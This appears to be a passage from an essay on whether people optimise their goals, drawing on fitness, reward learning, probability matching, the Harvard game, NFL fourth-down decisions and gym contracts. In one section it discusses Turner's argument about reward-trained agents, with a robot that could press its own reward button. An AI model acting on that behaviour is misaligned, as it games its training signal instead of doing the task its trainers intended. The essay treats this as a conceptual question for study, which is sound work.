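One of Ngo's readers asked where identities come from. A reply in the comments was that people adopt identities that fit their earlier ones, and that the process ultimately rests on what the brain has rewarded in the past. An established identity can withstand a great deal of punishment, and some people refuse to give theirs up even under torture. Juechems and Summerfield have the same difficulty explaining where setpoints come from. If people choose goals for their reward, and reward is progress towards a goal, the explanation is circular.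 They suggest that simple needs lead to more complex goals and that friends and advertising supply others, but they admit they don't know how people arrive at their goals.

### What evolution selected for

Evolution can explain at least the basic drives without circular reasoning. Hunger and sexual desire exist because they helped our ancestors to reproduce. But it doesn't follow that people are trying to reproduce as much as possible.

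*Inclusive genetic fitness* is, roughly, an organism's success in passing on copies of its genes, through its own children and by helping its relatives have more. A child carries half of a parent's genes and a niece carries a quarter of an aunt's, so someone who cared only about fitness would value two extra nieces as much as one extra child. Nate Soares, who works on AI risk, argued in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022) that people regularly trade fitness off against other things they value. He asked readers whether they would agree to die now if something made from their atoms would then spread their genes as effectively as possible, an offer a fitness maximiser would gladly accept.

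Yudkowsky had explained why people don't maximise genetic fitness in *Thou Art Godshatter*. Nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the twentieth century, and people feel no instinctive disgust at condoms. On this view, people are *adaptation-executors*, acting on drives that used to promote reproduction whether or not they still do. In the comments on Soares's essay, Ben Pace pointed out that a woman could now have 50 to 100 children by paying others to carry her eggs. If people were maximising fitness, there should be an enormous market for this.

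Shoshannah Tekofsky disagreed, saying she knew people who made every major decision with the number and quality of their offspring in mind. She thought people were mediocre fitness maximisers whose surroundings had changed too fast. In her view, sexual desire was a good guide to reproduction until contraception, and within a few generations most people would descend from those who wanted children for their own sake. She also argued that a person who knows the best action but is too afraid to take it can still be an optimizer, because fear limits which actions that person can take. That claim about fear would also need independent evidence.

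Tekofsky made the case in an essay that she later withdrew and marked *Deprecated*. One of her examples was a fertility doctor who secretly used his own sperm. A commenter replied that no such doctor was known to have used his wealth to pay surrogate mothers, which would have required only money. Tekofsky also wrote that during her first pregnancy, her own needs began to feel secondary to those of her family line. Another commenter answered that a fitness maximiser would already have cared about her cousins' children in the same way, though less strongly. A new feeling that starts with pregnancy looks much more like a specific drive to care for one's own child.

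Tekofsky concluded that she had been using "optimizer" in its everyday sense, in which someone can optimize for good grades and still keep an evening a week for a partner. In the strict sense, almost nobody maximises fitness. What people do is better evidence of this than Soares's thought experiment, because a fitness maximiser might well lie about the offer to avoid frightening off potential mates, but would still pay for the surrogates.

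### Whether reward becomes the aim

A similar argument applies to learning within a lifetime. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues that we shouldn't expect people to end up wanting reward just because reward shapes what they do. He describes someone who goes out for pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the meal, such as "the shop is nearby" and "it'll be fun to see my friends". Few of these thoughts were about reward, so the person mostly becomes more interested in pizza and friends.

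By Turner's test, a system is a reward optimizer if it would reliably choose the reward without the task over the task without the reward. He imagines a robot whose trainer taught it to put away rubbish by pressing a reward button when it did so. Once the robot understands the button, it could press the button itself, but this would train it to press buttons instead of tidying up, so a robot that cares about putting away rubbish has a reason not to. Training selected for high reward, but this doesn't show that the robot pursues reward, because training selected equally for anything that always accompanied it. Turner compares this with evolution, which selected for fitness without producing creatures that pursue it.

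The usual reply is that the argument applies only to model-free learners, which rely on what has worked before. A model-based learner that picks the action with the highest predicted reward does aim at reward, and people plan somewhat like this when a decision is important. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to a class of model-free algorithms. He had already conceded that some people care about reward for its own sake. In a footnote he guesses that, unless they were very hungry, most people would rather have the pleasure of pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure.

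However, people give their lives for others, and many say they would refuse to enter a machine that gave them a perfectly enjoyable simulated life. Those who think people maximise reward answer that people who refuse find the thought of abandoning their families so unpleasant that it outweighs the pleasures they imagine. That may be true, but then they are responding to how the prospect feels now rather than seeking the largest total of future reward. A person seeking that total would enter the machine, because she would soon forget her family and feel wonderful.

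The same distinction applies to drives. Suppose Mara could take a pill that made her feel her sister's approval whether or not she had it. If she takes the pill and cancels the transfer, she wanted the feeling. If she refuses the pill, she wants her sister to approve of her. In that case the drive explains how she came to want her sister's approval, but satisfying the drive isn't her goal.

de Font Reaulx, in slides from 2026, offers a third possibility, in which reward is evidence about how valuable something is. A person who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, although she has tasted nothing new. Information can change the value directly, and reward is only one source of information.

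### How long the list may grow

A theory of drives can explain any behaviour if we may add a drive whenever we need one. When Jon doesn't fill in the form, we can say he has a drive to avoid forms, but if he had filled it in, we could have said he has a drive for security. We are choosing setpoints to fit the behaviour, just as we chose a utility function to fit the twitching robot and so made it a perfect maximiser of utility.

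Researchers can largely fix the list of bodily drives in advance, because they can measure variables such as temperature and blood sugar, disturb them, and watch the animal correct them. Keramati and Gutkin restrict their theory to rewards with a regulatory system of this kind and say that extending it to social rewards and novelty remains a challenge. Two later papers apply the theory to nutrients. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) examines the appetite for salt, and *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024) examines the diets of simulated animals.

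Even here, the theory can be adjusted to fit the behaviour. To explain why people overeat very tasty food, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus $T$ to its reward. They show that if drive is the squared distance from the setpoint, an animal eating portions of size $K$ behaves as if its setpoint had risen by $T/2K$. If the setpoint is 10, the bonus is 4 and each portion supplies 1 unit, the animal acts as though it preferred a level of 12. From this alone, we can't tell whether it likes the taste or wants to be fatter. We could test this by changing how much each portion supplies. If each supplied 2 units for the same bonus, the apparent setpoint would fall to 11, whereas a real setpoint of 12 would not change.

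Researchers can also adjust the shape of the drive function. Keramati and Gutkin count it as a success that the animals in their model avoid risk. If drive is squared distance, an animal 4 units short earns 12 from a certain gain of 2, but an average of only 8 from an even chance of 4 or nothing. Juechems and Summerfield say that their framework also fits birds that take risks at dusk to store enough energy for a cold night. A bird that followed the squared-distance rule would avoid the risk and might freeze. To fit the bird's behaviour, the drive must stay high until the bird has enough food to survive. This change is reasonable only because biologists can measure how much food that is.

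Social drives lack such measurements so far. Giving Jon four of them, say dread, approval, novelty and identity, each with its own setpoint and strength, would mean using eight adjustable numbers to explain one choice among four plans. The numbers would have to come from other parts of his life, such as how he deals with the dentist, his phone contract and his sister's advice. If they then predicted both that he would leave the bank's form in the drawer and which change would get him to take it out, the drives would explain something that "Jon wants to save" does not.

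## What people do when someone else sets the objective

To explain why Jon leaves the bank's form in the drawer, we have to guess what he wants, what he can do and how much he dreads paperwork. An experimenter can remove much of this guesswork by giving people an objective, fixing their options and paying them by their score. We can then calculate the best possible score and measure how far short they fall. This is a stricter test than Afriat's index because people's choices have to fit the experimenter's objective, not just some utility function.

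Someone who chooses at random usually earns something, so it is more informative to measure from there:

$$S = \frac{\text{score} - \text{random score}}{\text{best score} - \text{random score}}.$$

A person who does no better than chance has $S = 0$, and a person who maximises has $S = 1$.

Paying people to pursue an objective doesn't guarantee that they adopt it. After an hour of pressing the same button, a participant may press the other one out of boredom. But if the payments are large, boredom is a less plausible explanation for a low score.

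### Betting on the less likely light

Suppose a green light comes on in 70% of trials and a red light in the rest, at random, and a participant earns money for each correct prediction. If she predicts green with probability $q$, whatever happened before, her chance of being right is

$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q.$$

This increases until $q = 1$, so she should always predict green, which is right 70% of the time. In many experiments, people instead predicted each light about as often as it came on, which psychologists call *probability matching*. A matcher is right only $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of the time. Random guessing is right 50% of the time, so a matcher's $S$ is 0.4.

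In three experiments, Shanks, Tunney and McCarthy (2002), in *A Re-Examination of Probability Matching and Rational Choice*, tested whether people would still fail to maximise when given large financial incentives, regular and meaningful feedback, and extensive training. Large proportions of participants in each experiment adopted the best strategy, and the payment, feedback and training all contributed. Shanks and his colleagues took this as support for rational choice theory. The result shows that many people can learn to maximise in this task, but it is weaker evidence about decisions that people make only once or twice, such as choosing a savings plan.

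*Rational After All* (2020), a later study, also found that people do better than matching predicts. It compared human adults with 20 Guinea baboons. The baboons tended to maximise, while the humans over-matched, choosing the likelier option more often than it was rewarded but not every time. Both tendencies grew stronger over time, especially in more complex tasks. For example, a person who predicts green 85% of the time is right in 64% of trials, so her $S$ is 0.7.

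One defence of matchers is that they are looking for a pattern. Someone who thinks the lights follow a hidden sequence has to predict red about 30% of the time for her predictions to resemble the sequence she has seen. If the lights are random, most of her predictions of red will be wrong, and she will appear to be matching. Gaissmaier and Schooler (2008), in *The smart potential behind probability matching*, describe earlier experiments in which people maximised more when a second task occupied their verbal memory, which presumably left them less able to search for patterns. Gaissmaier and Schooler also found that people who matched when the sequence was random were more likely to find a pattern when there was one.

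Searching for a pattern can be worthwhile. Suppose a participant has 1,000 trials and matches for the first 200 while she looks for a pattern. If she finds nothing and then always predicts green, she will be right about 676 times, compared with 700 if she had predicted green from the start. If she finds a pattern that predicts every light, she will be right about 916 times. The search therefore raises her expected number of correct answers if her chance of finding such a pattern is above 10%. But this can't justify matching near the end of the experiment, when even a perfect pattern would add only a few correct answers.

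People also match when there is no sequence to learn. Rubinstein (2002) asked two classes of students to guess the colours of five cards in sealed envelopes. The students knew the mix of colours in the deck, and green was the most common of the four. He told them to imagine winning a prize for each correct guess, so the best answer was five greens. Only 42% of the 50 students in one class and 38% of the 74 in the other gave that answer. About 30% matched, by guessing two greens and one of each other colour. If 40% of the deck were green, five greens would win two prizes on average, while the matching answer would win 1.4.

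Koehler and James (2009), in *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty*, suggest that matching starts from a quick intuition. If green comes on three times in four, people expect three greens in the next four trials, so predicting green three times comes readily to mind. People who do this are answering the easy question of how often green will appear instead of the harder one of how often to predict it. Koehler and James found that participants still matched when they couldn't exploit any pattern, and that many matchers rated maximising as the better strategy once someone described it to them. So these people wanted more correct answers but hadn't thought of the best way to get them, like the version of Jon who has never heard of automatic transfers.

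Ellerby and Tunney's *The effects of heuristics and apophenia on probabilistic choice* provides further evidence for this explanation. Participants who relied on strategy more than on intuition maximised more in every condition. In one analysis, apophenia, the tendency to see patterns in noise, seemed to increase matching, but the effect came from an unexpected link between apophenia and people's estimates of the probabilities. Searching for patterns probably explains some matching, especially early in a long task, but it doesn't explain Rubinstein's result very well.

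### When the better-paying button is the worse choice

The psychologist Richard Herrnstein studied choices that change what is available later, unlike predictions in the light task, which don't affect the lights. In *Rational Choice Theory* (1990), he argued that people and animals tend to divide their behaviour so that every option they use brings the same average reward. The process behind this, *melioration*, is a gradual shift towards whichever option is more rewarding at the moment, regardless of the effect on later rewards. For example, a novice typist who looks at the keys types faster now but may never learn to touch-type.

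The task known as the Harvard game sets melioration against maximisation. A player repeatedly presses one of two buttons, which we can call patient and tempting. If $n$ is the number of times she pressed the patient button in her last ten choices, the chances of a reward are

$$P(\text{patient}) = \frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{n}{10}, \qquad P(\text{tempting}) = \frac{1}{3} + \frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{n}{10}.$$

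The chance of a reward on the next press is always higher by one third with the tempting button. But pressing it instead of the patient button lowers $n$ by one for the next ten choices, which reduces the chance of a reward on each of them by one fifteenth. On average, the player gains a third of a reward now and loses two thirds later. She should press the patient button until the last five choices, when too few remain for the later loss to outweigh the immediate gain.

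Sims, Neth and colleagues (2013), in *Melioration as Rational Choice*, had twelve students play this game for 800 choices and paid them 2 cents for each reward. They told the students to earn as much as possible, and said that their earnings would depend on their choices and could range from about $5 to $11. They didn't explain how past choices affected the rewards. Pressing only the patient button would have earned $10.67 on average, and pressing only the tempting one $5.33.

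The students earned $7.72 on average, and the best earned $9.92. Choosing by coin toss would have earned $8.00 on average, so the students' average $S$ was slightly below zero. Seven students clearly favoured the tempting button and three the patient one, and the group didn't improve significantly with practice.

Herrnstein thought this behaviour challenged the theory that people maximise. Herrnstein and colleagues (1993) proposed that it has both motivational and cognitive sources. Other researchers have blamed impulsiveness or weak self-control. Sims and colleagues dispute this, because the students had to work out the rules of the game from their own wins and losses. They built a computer model of an ideal learner that starts with no information about how many past choices matter, which sequences are equivalent, or how often each button gives a reward. It updates its beliefs by Bayes'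 rule after every reward or failure.

Sims and colleagues first gave the model each student's history. After 400 choices, about half of the students had seen evidence suggesting that always pressing the patient button was the *worst* strategy. Students whose evidence favoured the patient button more strongly also went on to press it more. Because the students' own choices had produced this evidence, the researchers then had the model play the game itself. It too came to favour the tempting button, although its objective was to maximise its total reward.

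When the model pressed the buttons at random, it needed more than 20,000 choices to discover that the patient button was better, which would take a person nearly 24 hours in the laboratory. Pressing the patient button three times out of four didn't help, because the occasional tempting press was then rewarded almost every time. Repeating the previous choice 75% of the time did help. It produced longer runs of the same button, and the model could then learn the rules fairly well within about 800 choices.

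Under the game's formulas, a student who pressed the patient button 50 times in a row and then the tempting one 50 times would win about 32 rewards in the first run and 20 in the second. Someone who knew that her earnings depended on her choices could have thought of this test. Sims and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't settle whether the students explored the game as well as they could. Their model also starts without assumptions that help people learn, such as an expectation that relationships follow a straight line. Even so, the result is a good reason not to infer impulsiveness from a low score in this game, since a student can meliorate either because she wants the quick reward or because she has concluded that meliorating earns the most.

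The two explanations predict different responses to better information. If the students are mistaken about the rules, clearer information should help them, and people do maximise more when rewards depend on fewer past choices or when lights show how many recent choices were patient. However, Sims and colleagues acknowledge that no experiment that gave people hints about the rules has eliminated melioration.

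In *A Re-Examination of Melioration and Rational Choice*, Tunney and Shanks (2002) found that people made choices consistent with maximisation when the buttons changed the size of the payments, but meliorated when the buttons changed the probability of being paid. Practice without rewards helped them overcome this. These results fit the idea that people meliorate when the effects of their choices are hard to learn, because people can see the size of a payment after receiving it once but need many presses to estimate a probability. *Strategies using recent feedback lead to matching or maximising behaviours* (2018) largely reproduced the earlier behaviour in an extended version of the game.

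Herrnstein's followers have used melioration to explain addiction. Sims and colleagues reject the laboratory evidence for that explanation, but they don't claim that smoking is rational. Their theory is about people who haven't learned the rules, so it doesn't apply to the many smokers who know what smoking does to their health and continue anyway.

### Pointing for money

People perform best in the pointing experiment by Trommershäuser, Maloney and Landy, a task that takes less than a second. They had to touch a small target while avoiding an overlapping penalty circle, and most won nearly as much as was possible given their unsteadiness.

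A simpler version shows what they had to get right. Suppose the target is a vertical strip 20 mm wide and worth 100 points, and any touch to the left of it costs 500. Touches to the right of it score nothing. If a person's touches scatter around her aim in a bell curve, her average score is

$$100\,P(\text{target}) - 500\,P(\text{penalty}).$$

The best aim depends on the standard deviation of the scatter.

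| Scatter | Average score from aiming at the centre | Best aim | Average score from the best aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 84 | 2.2 mm right of centre | 90 |
| 10 mm | −11 | 9.0 mm right of centre | 37 |

The less steady person should aim almost at the far edge of the target, although she will then miss it about half the time. If she aimed at the centre, she would lose points on average.

People can earn close to the maximum even when their aim is slightly off, however. The steadier person in the table would lose only about one point if she aimed 1 mm too close to the penalty. In *Planning Rapid Movements to Maximize Gain in Scenes With Multiple Regions*, Wu, Trommershäuser and colleagues tested people with several reward and penalty regions. Five out of six participants had earnings indistinguishable from the best possible, even though the participants' aims were slightly off. Part of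 the difference between the two tasks is that small errors in aim barely reduce earnings, whereas every prediction of red in the light task lowers the expected score by the same amount.

Trommershäuser, Maloney and Landy (2008) reported in *Decision Making, Movement Planning, and Statistical Decision Theory* that people typically fail to maximise expected gain when they choose between gambles, and often misjudge rare events, but often come close to the maximum in mathematically equivalent movement tasks. *Humans Rapidly Estimate Expected Gain in Movement Planning* suggests that the movement itself isn't essential to this success. Participants chose between two arrangements of targets and penalties, and preferred the one with the higher expected gain whether they answered by pointing quickly or by pressing a key.

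*Economic decision-making compared with an equivalent motor task* (Wu, Delgado and Maloney, 2009) gave the same people the same lotteries in two forms. In the ordinary form, participants saw the probability of winning. In the movement form, that probability was their own chance of hitting a target in time. They took more risks in the movement form. With ordinary lotteries, they gave too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones, which is a common finding. With movements they made the opposite errors, giving too little weight to small probabilities and too much to large ones.

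Jarvstad, Hahn and colleagues (2013), in *Perceptuo-motor, cognitive, and description-based decision-making seem equally good*, argued that people are no better at movement decisions than at cognitive ones. They attributed the apparent gap to differences in how researchers had assessed performance in the two kinds of task. When they removed those differences, people did about equally well in both, and better than the classic experiments on gambles suggest. Who was choosing predicted the choices better than the kind of task did.

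People's ability to plan movements also has limits. In *Sub-Optimal Allocation of Time in Sequential Movements*, Wu, Dal Martello and Maloney (2009) asked people to touch two targets in sequence, with limited time to divide between them. Everyone spent too long on the first movement, even when the second target was worth five times as much.

Another limit is that the original pointing study calculated the best score by taking each person's scatter as given, but people can often make their movements more precise, for example by using more of the time available. Jarvstad, Hahn and colleagues (2014), in *Are perceptuo-motor decisions really more optimal than cognitive decisions?*, found that participants didn't optimise such basic influences on their performance. They could therefore be close to the best score for their actual scatter but further from the best score they could have achieved.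 The same problem of deciding what belongs in the option set arises with Mara's self-control.

### Fourth down

Laboratory participants are usually beginners playing for small sums, so perhaps experts with more at stake would do better. The economist David Romer tested this with coaches in the National Football League, the top league in American football. They earned roughly $3 million a year on average, and more than a fifth of them lost or left their jobs each year. The rules also give coaches a clear objective, which is to win the game.

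A team has four attempts, called downs, to move the ball ten yards, and earns another four if it succeeds. On the fourth down, it can try to gain the remaining yards, called going for it. If it fails, its opponent gets the ball where the play ended. The team can instead punt, kicking the ball to the opponent much further up the field, or attempt a field goal, a kick worth three points. Carrying the ball over the goal line scores a touchdown, usually worth seven.

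Romer (2005), in *Do Firms Maximize?*, which appeared in a journal in 2006, estimated how many points each position on the field is worth. If $V_i$ is the value of situation $i$ to the team with the ball, then

$$V_i = E[P + B\,V_j].$$

Here $P$ is the team's points minus its opponent's before the next situation $j$, and $B$ is 1 if the team still has the ball then and −1 if its opponent has it. Each value depends on the others, so Romer estimated all of them together from 11,112 situations in the first quarters of 732 games, played between 1998 and 2000. He used first quarters because late in a game the value of a point depends heavily on the score.

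One example is a team two yards from the goal line on fourth down. A field goal is almost certain and scores three points, while trying for a touchdown has about a three-in-seven chance of scoring seven. The immediate points are therefore equal on average. But after a score, the team has to kick the ball to its opponent, which costs it about 0.6 points, so a field goal is really worth 2.4 and a touchdown 6.4. If the attempt fails, the opponent is trapped near its own goal line, which is worth about 1.5 points to the team that failed. With a 45% chance of success, going for it is worth

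$$0.45 \times 6.4 + 0.55 \times 1.5 \approx 3.7$$

points, well above the 2.4 for the kick. It would be the better choice even if the chance of success were only 20%. Romer estimates that going for it here raises a team's chance of winning by about 3 percentage points, but teams in this position kicked all nine times.

Teams showed the same caution all over the field. They kicked on 959 of the 1,068 fourth downs where Romer's analysis favoured going for it, and went for it on only nine of the 1,604 where it favoured kicking. He estimated that better choices would raise a team's chance of winning a game by about 2.1 percentage points, a modest gain of slightly more than one extra win every three seasons.

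Romer considered several defences of the coaches. He estimated that seven early points raise the chance of winning 2.4 times as much as three do, so the safety of three points is no reason to settle for them. Teams so rarely went for it on fourth down that he had used third-down plays to estimate the results. When he checked 1,338 actual fourth-down attempts from throughout the games, the results were almost exactly what he had estimated. He also found no sign that a failed play damaged a team's momentum. Coaches know things about their players that his averages omit, but this can't easily explain why, in their own half, they went for it on only 7 of the 512 fourth downs where his analysis favoured it.

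A harder objection is that opponents would adapt. Aaron Schatz, the editor of a football statistics site, told Scientific American that if teams went for it more often, opponents would defend very differently, which would change the success rate. Romer had considered such reactions and thought they would be small, since few plays would change. In any case, the chance of scoring from two yards out would have to fall by more than half before kicking became the better choice.

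Romer offered two explanations. Coaches may have an objective other than simply winning, because they, the owners or the fans dislike seeing the chance of winning fall after a failed gamble, whether or not the team eventually wins. This would explain some of the choices only if they gave such falls about three times as much weight as equal rises. Alternatively, coaches may want only to win but fail to maximise their chances because they rely on intuition that makes them too cautious.

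He also proposed a way to tell which explanation is right. Better data and analysis should gradually lead coaches to go for it more often if their caution was a mistake, but not if it reflected their preferences. For years, the evidence seemed to favour preferences. The rate of fourth-down attempts stayed about the same from 2002 to 2006, according to Scientific American. Later analysts built their own models, and The New York Times published one that recommended a choice for each fourth down in real time. Its advice also differed greatly from what coaches usually did. *What was lost?*, which describes this work up to 2015, reports no known evidence that coaches had changed their decisions in response to Romer.

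From about 2018, teams began to go for it much more often. This fits Romer's prediction about mistakes, although the correction took more than a decade. It isn't conclusive, because the coaches' incentives may have changed too. When everyone punts, a coach who gambles and fails risks taking the blame alone. Once commentators can cite a model to argue that he should have gone for it, they can blame him for punting. So a coach who cared only about keeping his job would also have switched, and his earlier punts would not have been mistakes given that objective.

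### What payment can improve

High pay did not stop coaches from choosing badly, but payment did help people in the light task. *Can Cognitive Discovery Be Incentivized With Money?* (Osborn Popp, Newell and colleagues, 2025) helps to explain the difference. In five experiments using a classic task, financial incentives had no effect on how well people discovered the rule that sorts objects into categories. In a sixth, where people had to recognise the categories but not learn them, incentives had a large effect on response times and a small effect on performance.

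Money can make people try harder, but effort doesn't always reveal a better option. Always predicting green is simple, and a participant who has thought of it needs only the patience to keep doing it. But in the Harvard game, a student can follow every reward closely and still become more convinced that the tempting button is better.

People come closest to the maximum when they can practise many times and can tell from the feedback which choice is better. In the pointing task, participants see where each touch lands and how much it earns. Football coaches get much less useful feedback. Suppose a coach used only wins and losses to learn whether to go for it from the two-yard line. To detect a difference of 3 percentage points in the chance of winning with reasonable confidence, he would need about 2,200 games with each choice, and a team in Romer's sample played 16 regular-season games a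 year. No coach could have learned this from his own career, but someone with records from the whole league could calculate it.

Jon gets even less feedback on his savings. He sees one total at the end of the year, and his bank statement doesn't show what his balance would have been under the other three plans.

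## What people do about goals they declare themselves

Jon chose the goal of saving himself, so we can't explain his neglect of it by saying that someone else imposed it on him. But declaring a goal takes almost no effort, and a person can do it sincerely and then do little to pursue the goal. Researchers have measured how often this happens, and they disagree about why.

### From intention to action

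Psychologists usually ask people what they intend to do and check later whether they did it. McDermott (2016) gives the average correlation between the two as 0.53 across many kinds of behaviour, so intentions account for 28% of the variance in behaviour. But as Sheeran and Webb (2016) point out in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, we can't tell from a correlation how much behaviour would change if intentions did. Someone who has jogged for years will intend to jog next week and will do it, but habit may explain both.

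*Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) reviews 47 experiments that had strengthened the intentions of a randomly chosen group. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the treated group scored higher than about 75% of the control group on intention, but only about 64% on behaviour.

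Prestwich (2015) takes this as a sign that intentions control behaviour less than the correlations had suggested. The numbers don't clearly support that. Suppose intentions caused the whole correlation. In a simple linear model, the expected change in behaviour would then be

$$0.53 \times 0.66 \approx 0.35$$

standard deviations, almost exactly what Webb and Sheeran found. The treatments may have worked in other ways too, since a leaflet that persuades people to save may also tell them how, so intentions may deserve less of the credit. Rhodes and Dickau (2012) found a weaker effect in experiments on physical activity.

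Prestwich also describes how to locate the gap by sorting people according to whether they intended to act and whether they did. In a 2002 review, Sheeran found that typically 47% of those who intended to do something didn't do it, while only 7% of those who didn't intend to do it did it anyway. So most of the gap comes from people who intend to act but don't. Doing what you intended is a much easier test to pass than maximising. Jon would pass it if he intended to set up a monthly reminder and did so, although the transfer would save him twice as much.

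### Paying not to go to the gym

A gym contract is better evidence of people's goals than a questionnaire, because people pay for it. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006) followed 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England. At the two larger clubs, members could pay a flat fee of $70 to $85 a month or buy a ten-visit pass for $100. At $75, the flat fee is cheaper only for someone who goes more than 7.5 times a month.

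The 866 members who chose the monthly contract without a large subsidy went an average of 4.36 times a month in their first six months and paid $17.27 per visit. About 80% of them would have saved money by buying passes for the same number of visits. Those who joined early in the study lost an average of $614 out of $1,423 over their whole membership.

Members were also slow to leave. The monthly contract renewed automatically until the member cancelled in person or by letter. On average, 2.31 full months passed between a member's last visit and the end of the contract, at a cost of $187. For one member in five, the delay was at least four months. People on the monthly contract, who paid extra to be able to leave at any time, were 17% more likely to still be members after a year than people whose annual contract expired on its own.

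DellaVigna and Malmendier think the members expected too much of themselves. They asked 48 gym-goers in a Californian shopping mall how often they would go in the following month. The average answer was 9.5 visits, while members in the New England data actually averaged 4.17. Someone who went 9.5 times would be right to pay the flat fee. When the researchers asked the same people to imagine going five times a month, 30 of the 48 preferred the pass. The survey is small, and nobody checked how often these people went.

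Overconfidence can also explain the slow cancellations. Economists often describe impatience by giving a pay-off $t$ days away a weight of

$$\beta\,\delta^{t},$$

with $\beta$ below 1, while a pay-off today has its full weight. The factor $\delta$ is so close to 1 over a few days that we can ignore it. Suppose that cancelling costs a member $15 worth of bother and saves her $1 a day, and that her $\beta$ is 0.7. Cancelling today feels like a cost of 15, but cancelling tomorrow feels like $0.7 \times (15+1) = 11.2$, so she would rather do it tomorrow. If she wrongly believes that she will be more patient by then, she expects to cancel tomorrow, and the next day she faces the same choice.

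A member who knows she is impatient realises that "tomorrow" may mean much later. Waiting $n$ days appeals to her only if $0.7 \times (15+n)$ is less than 15, so she would wait six days at most. DellaVigna and Malmendier's fuller model, in which the bother varies from day to day, gives a similar result. Members who foresaw their impatience would delay for less than 15 days on average even if $\beta$ were 0.5, whereas members who didn't foresee it, with a $\beta$ of 0.7, would delay for about as long as real members did.

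Other mistakes could produce the same pattern. People may overestimate how efficiently they will deal with chores in general, and sales staff may have pressed them to take the monthly contract. It is less likely that they didn't know they could pay per visit. Members of one health insurance plan had a list showing a price of $6 a visit, yet those who took the monthly contract paid $10.31 a visit.

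### Failing by default

Anna Salamon offers a simpler explanation in *Humans are not automatically strategic*. She was replying to a post that imagined a man who wants only to be the best comedian ever, and who prepares by watching old episodes of a *Garfield* cartoon. Salamon compares such failures to an eight-year-old failing a calculus test. Most possible answers are wrong and nothing guides him to the right ones, so there is no need to suppose that he is afraid of success. Similarly, most ways of pursuing a goal are very ineffective, and she thinks that neither evolution nor culture has pushed people strongly enough towards the few that work.

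She grants that people have goals in some limited senses. They tell stories about what they are aiming for, look for activities that match those stories, and sometimes feel glad or disappointed at the result. But they don't automatically ask exactly what they are trying to achieve, how they would know if they had achieved it, or which methods have worked for other people. Mostly they act from habit or convenience, or remember the goal and do something that feels associated with it, as the comedian does with funny cartoons.

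If this is the whole explanation, showing people a better method should be enough. That fits the matchers who recognised the better strategy once someone had described it to them, but not the insured gym members, who had the prices in front of them, or Jon in the version where he compared the plans and found the transfer best.

chrislakin, who extended Salamon's list to people trying to improve their emotional lives, draws a different conclusion. He asks why someone who wants to learn Chinese downloads Duolingo, a language app, and why someone who wants to get fit sticks to whatever is most fun and sociable. His guess is that they are optimizing for something other than results.

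When people neglect a declared goal that they know how to pursue, they may hold the goal and fail at it, may have misreported their aim, or may also have other goals and be giving up some of one for more of another.

### Weakness of will

Philosophers traditionally define weakness of will as acting against one's own judgement of what is best. Richard Holton proposed that the central cases are instead failures to act on one's intentions. *Weakness of will as intention-violation* (2007) explains that he counts only changes of plan that a person makes when she should have stuck to her intention. If Jon thinks the transfer is best but never resolves to set it up, he is weak-willed only in the traditional sense. If he resolves in January to fill in the form, then in February puts it off until March, he is weak-willed in Holton's sense too. If he drops the plan because he has lost his job, he is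 not weak-willed in either sense.

*What in the world is weakness of will?* reports experiments on how people use the phrase "weakness of will" and concludes that the everyday idea is a cluster of features that no single definition captures. Stroud and Svirsky (2025) say in *Notes to Weakness of Will* that Holton became less sure that his account matched ordinary usage.

The best evidence that people hold goals they expect to fail at is that some of them ask for help against themselves. If a person always picks what scores highest on a fixed objective $f$, she gains nothing by giving up options, because for any smaller set $X'$ inside $X$,

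$$\max_{x \in X'} f(x) \;\le\; \max_{x \in X} f(x).$$

Someone who uses a *commitment device*, which removes or penalises some of her future options, presumably expects to choose by a different standard later.

In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin offered 710 clients of a Philippine bank an account that locked their money away until they reached a date or a sum they had chosen. It paid no extra interest, but 28% opened one. After a year, average balances had grown by 81 percentage points more among clients who received the offer than in a control group. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010), Xavier Giné, Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers an account whose balance they would forfeit if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Only 11% accepted, but smokers who received the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the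 test than those who didn't.

Demand for commitment contracts is an imperfect measure of self-control problems. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, offered gym members some contracts that penalised them for going too rarely and others that penalised them for going too often. About half of those who accepted the first kind also accepted the second. They are unlikely to have needed both, so some of the demand probably came from confusion or a wish to go along with the offer. Low demand is also ambiguous, because people who overestimate their self-control see no need for a commitment contract.

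In *Incentives to Exercise*, Charness and Gneezy (2009) paid people to visit a gym a number of times in one month. In two studies, attendance stayed well above that of control groups after the payments ended, entirely because of people who hadn't gone regularly before. The payments may have helped these people overcome an obstacle to something they already wanted, or the month of visits may have given them a new taste for exercise.

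### Statements that misreport the aim

Someone who declares a goal is also reporting on their own mind, and such reports can be wrong. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers which of four pairs of stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but 40% of shoppers chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. None mentioned position when giving their reasons, and nearly all denied its influence when asked about it.

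Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. In some trials, the experimenters used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the switch in no more than about a quarter of these trials. In the rest, they often explained a choice they hadn't made, an effect known as *choice blindness*. Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) gave people a survey of moral opinions that secretly reversed some of their answers. 69% missed at least one of two reversals, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

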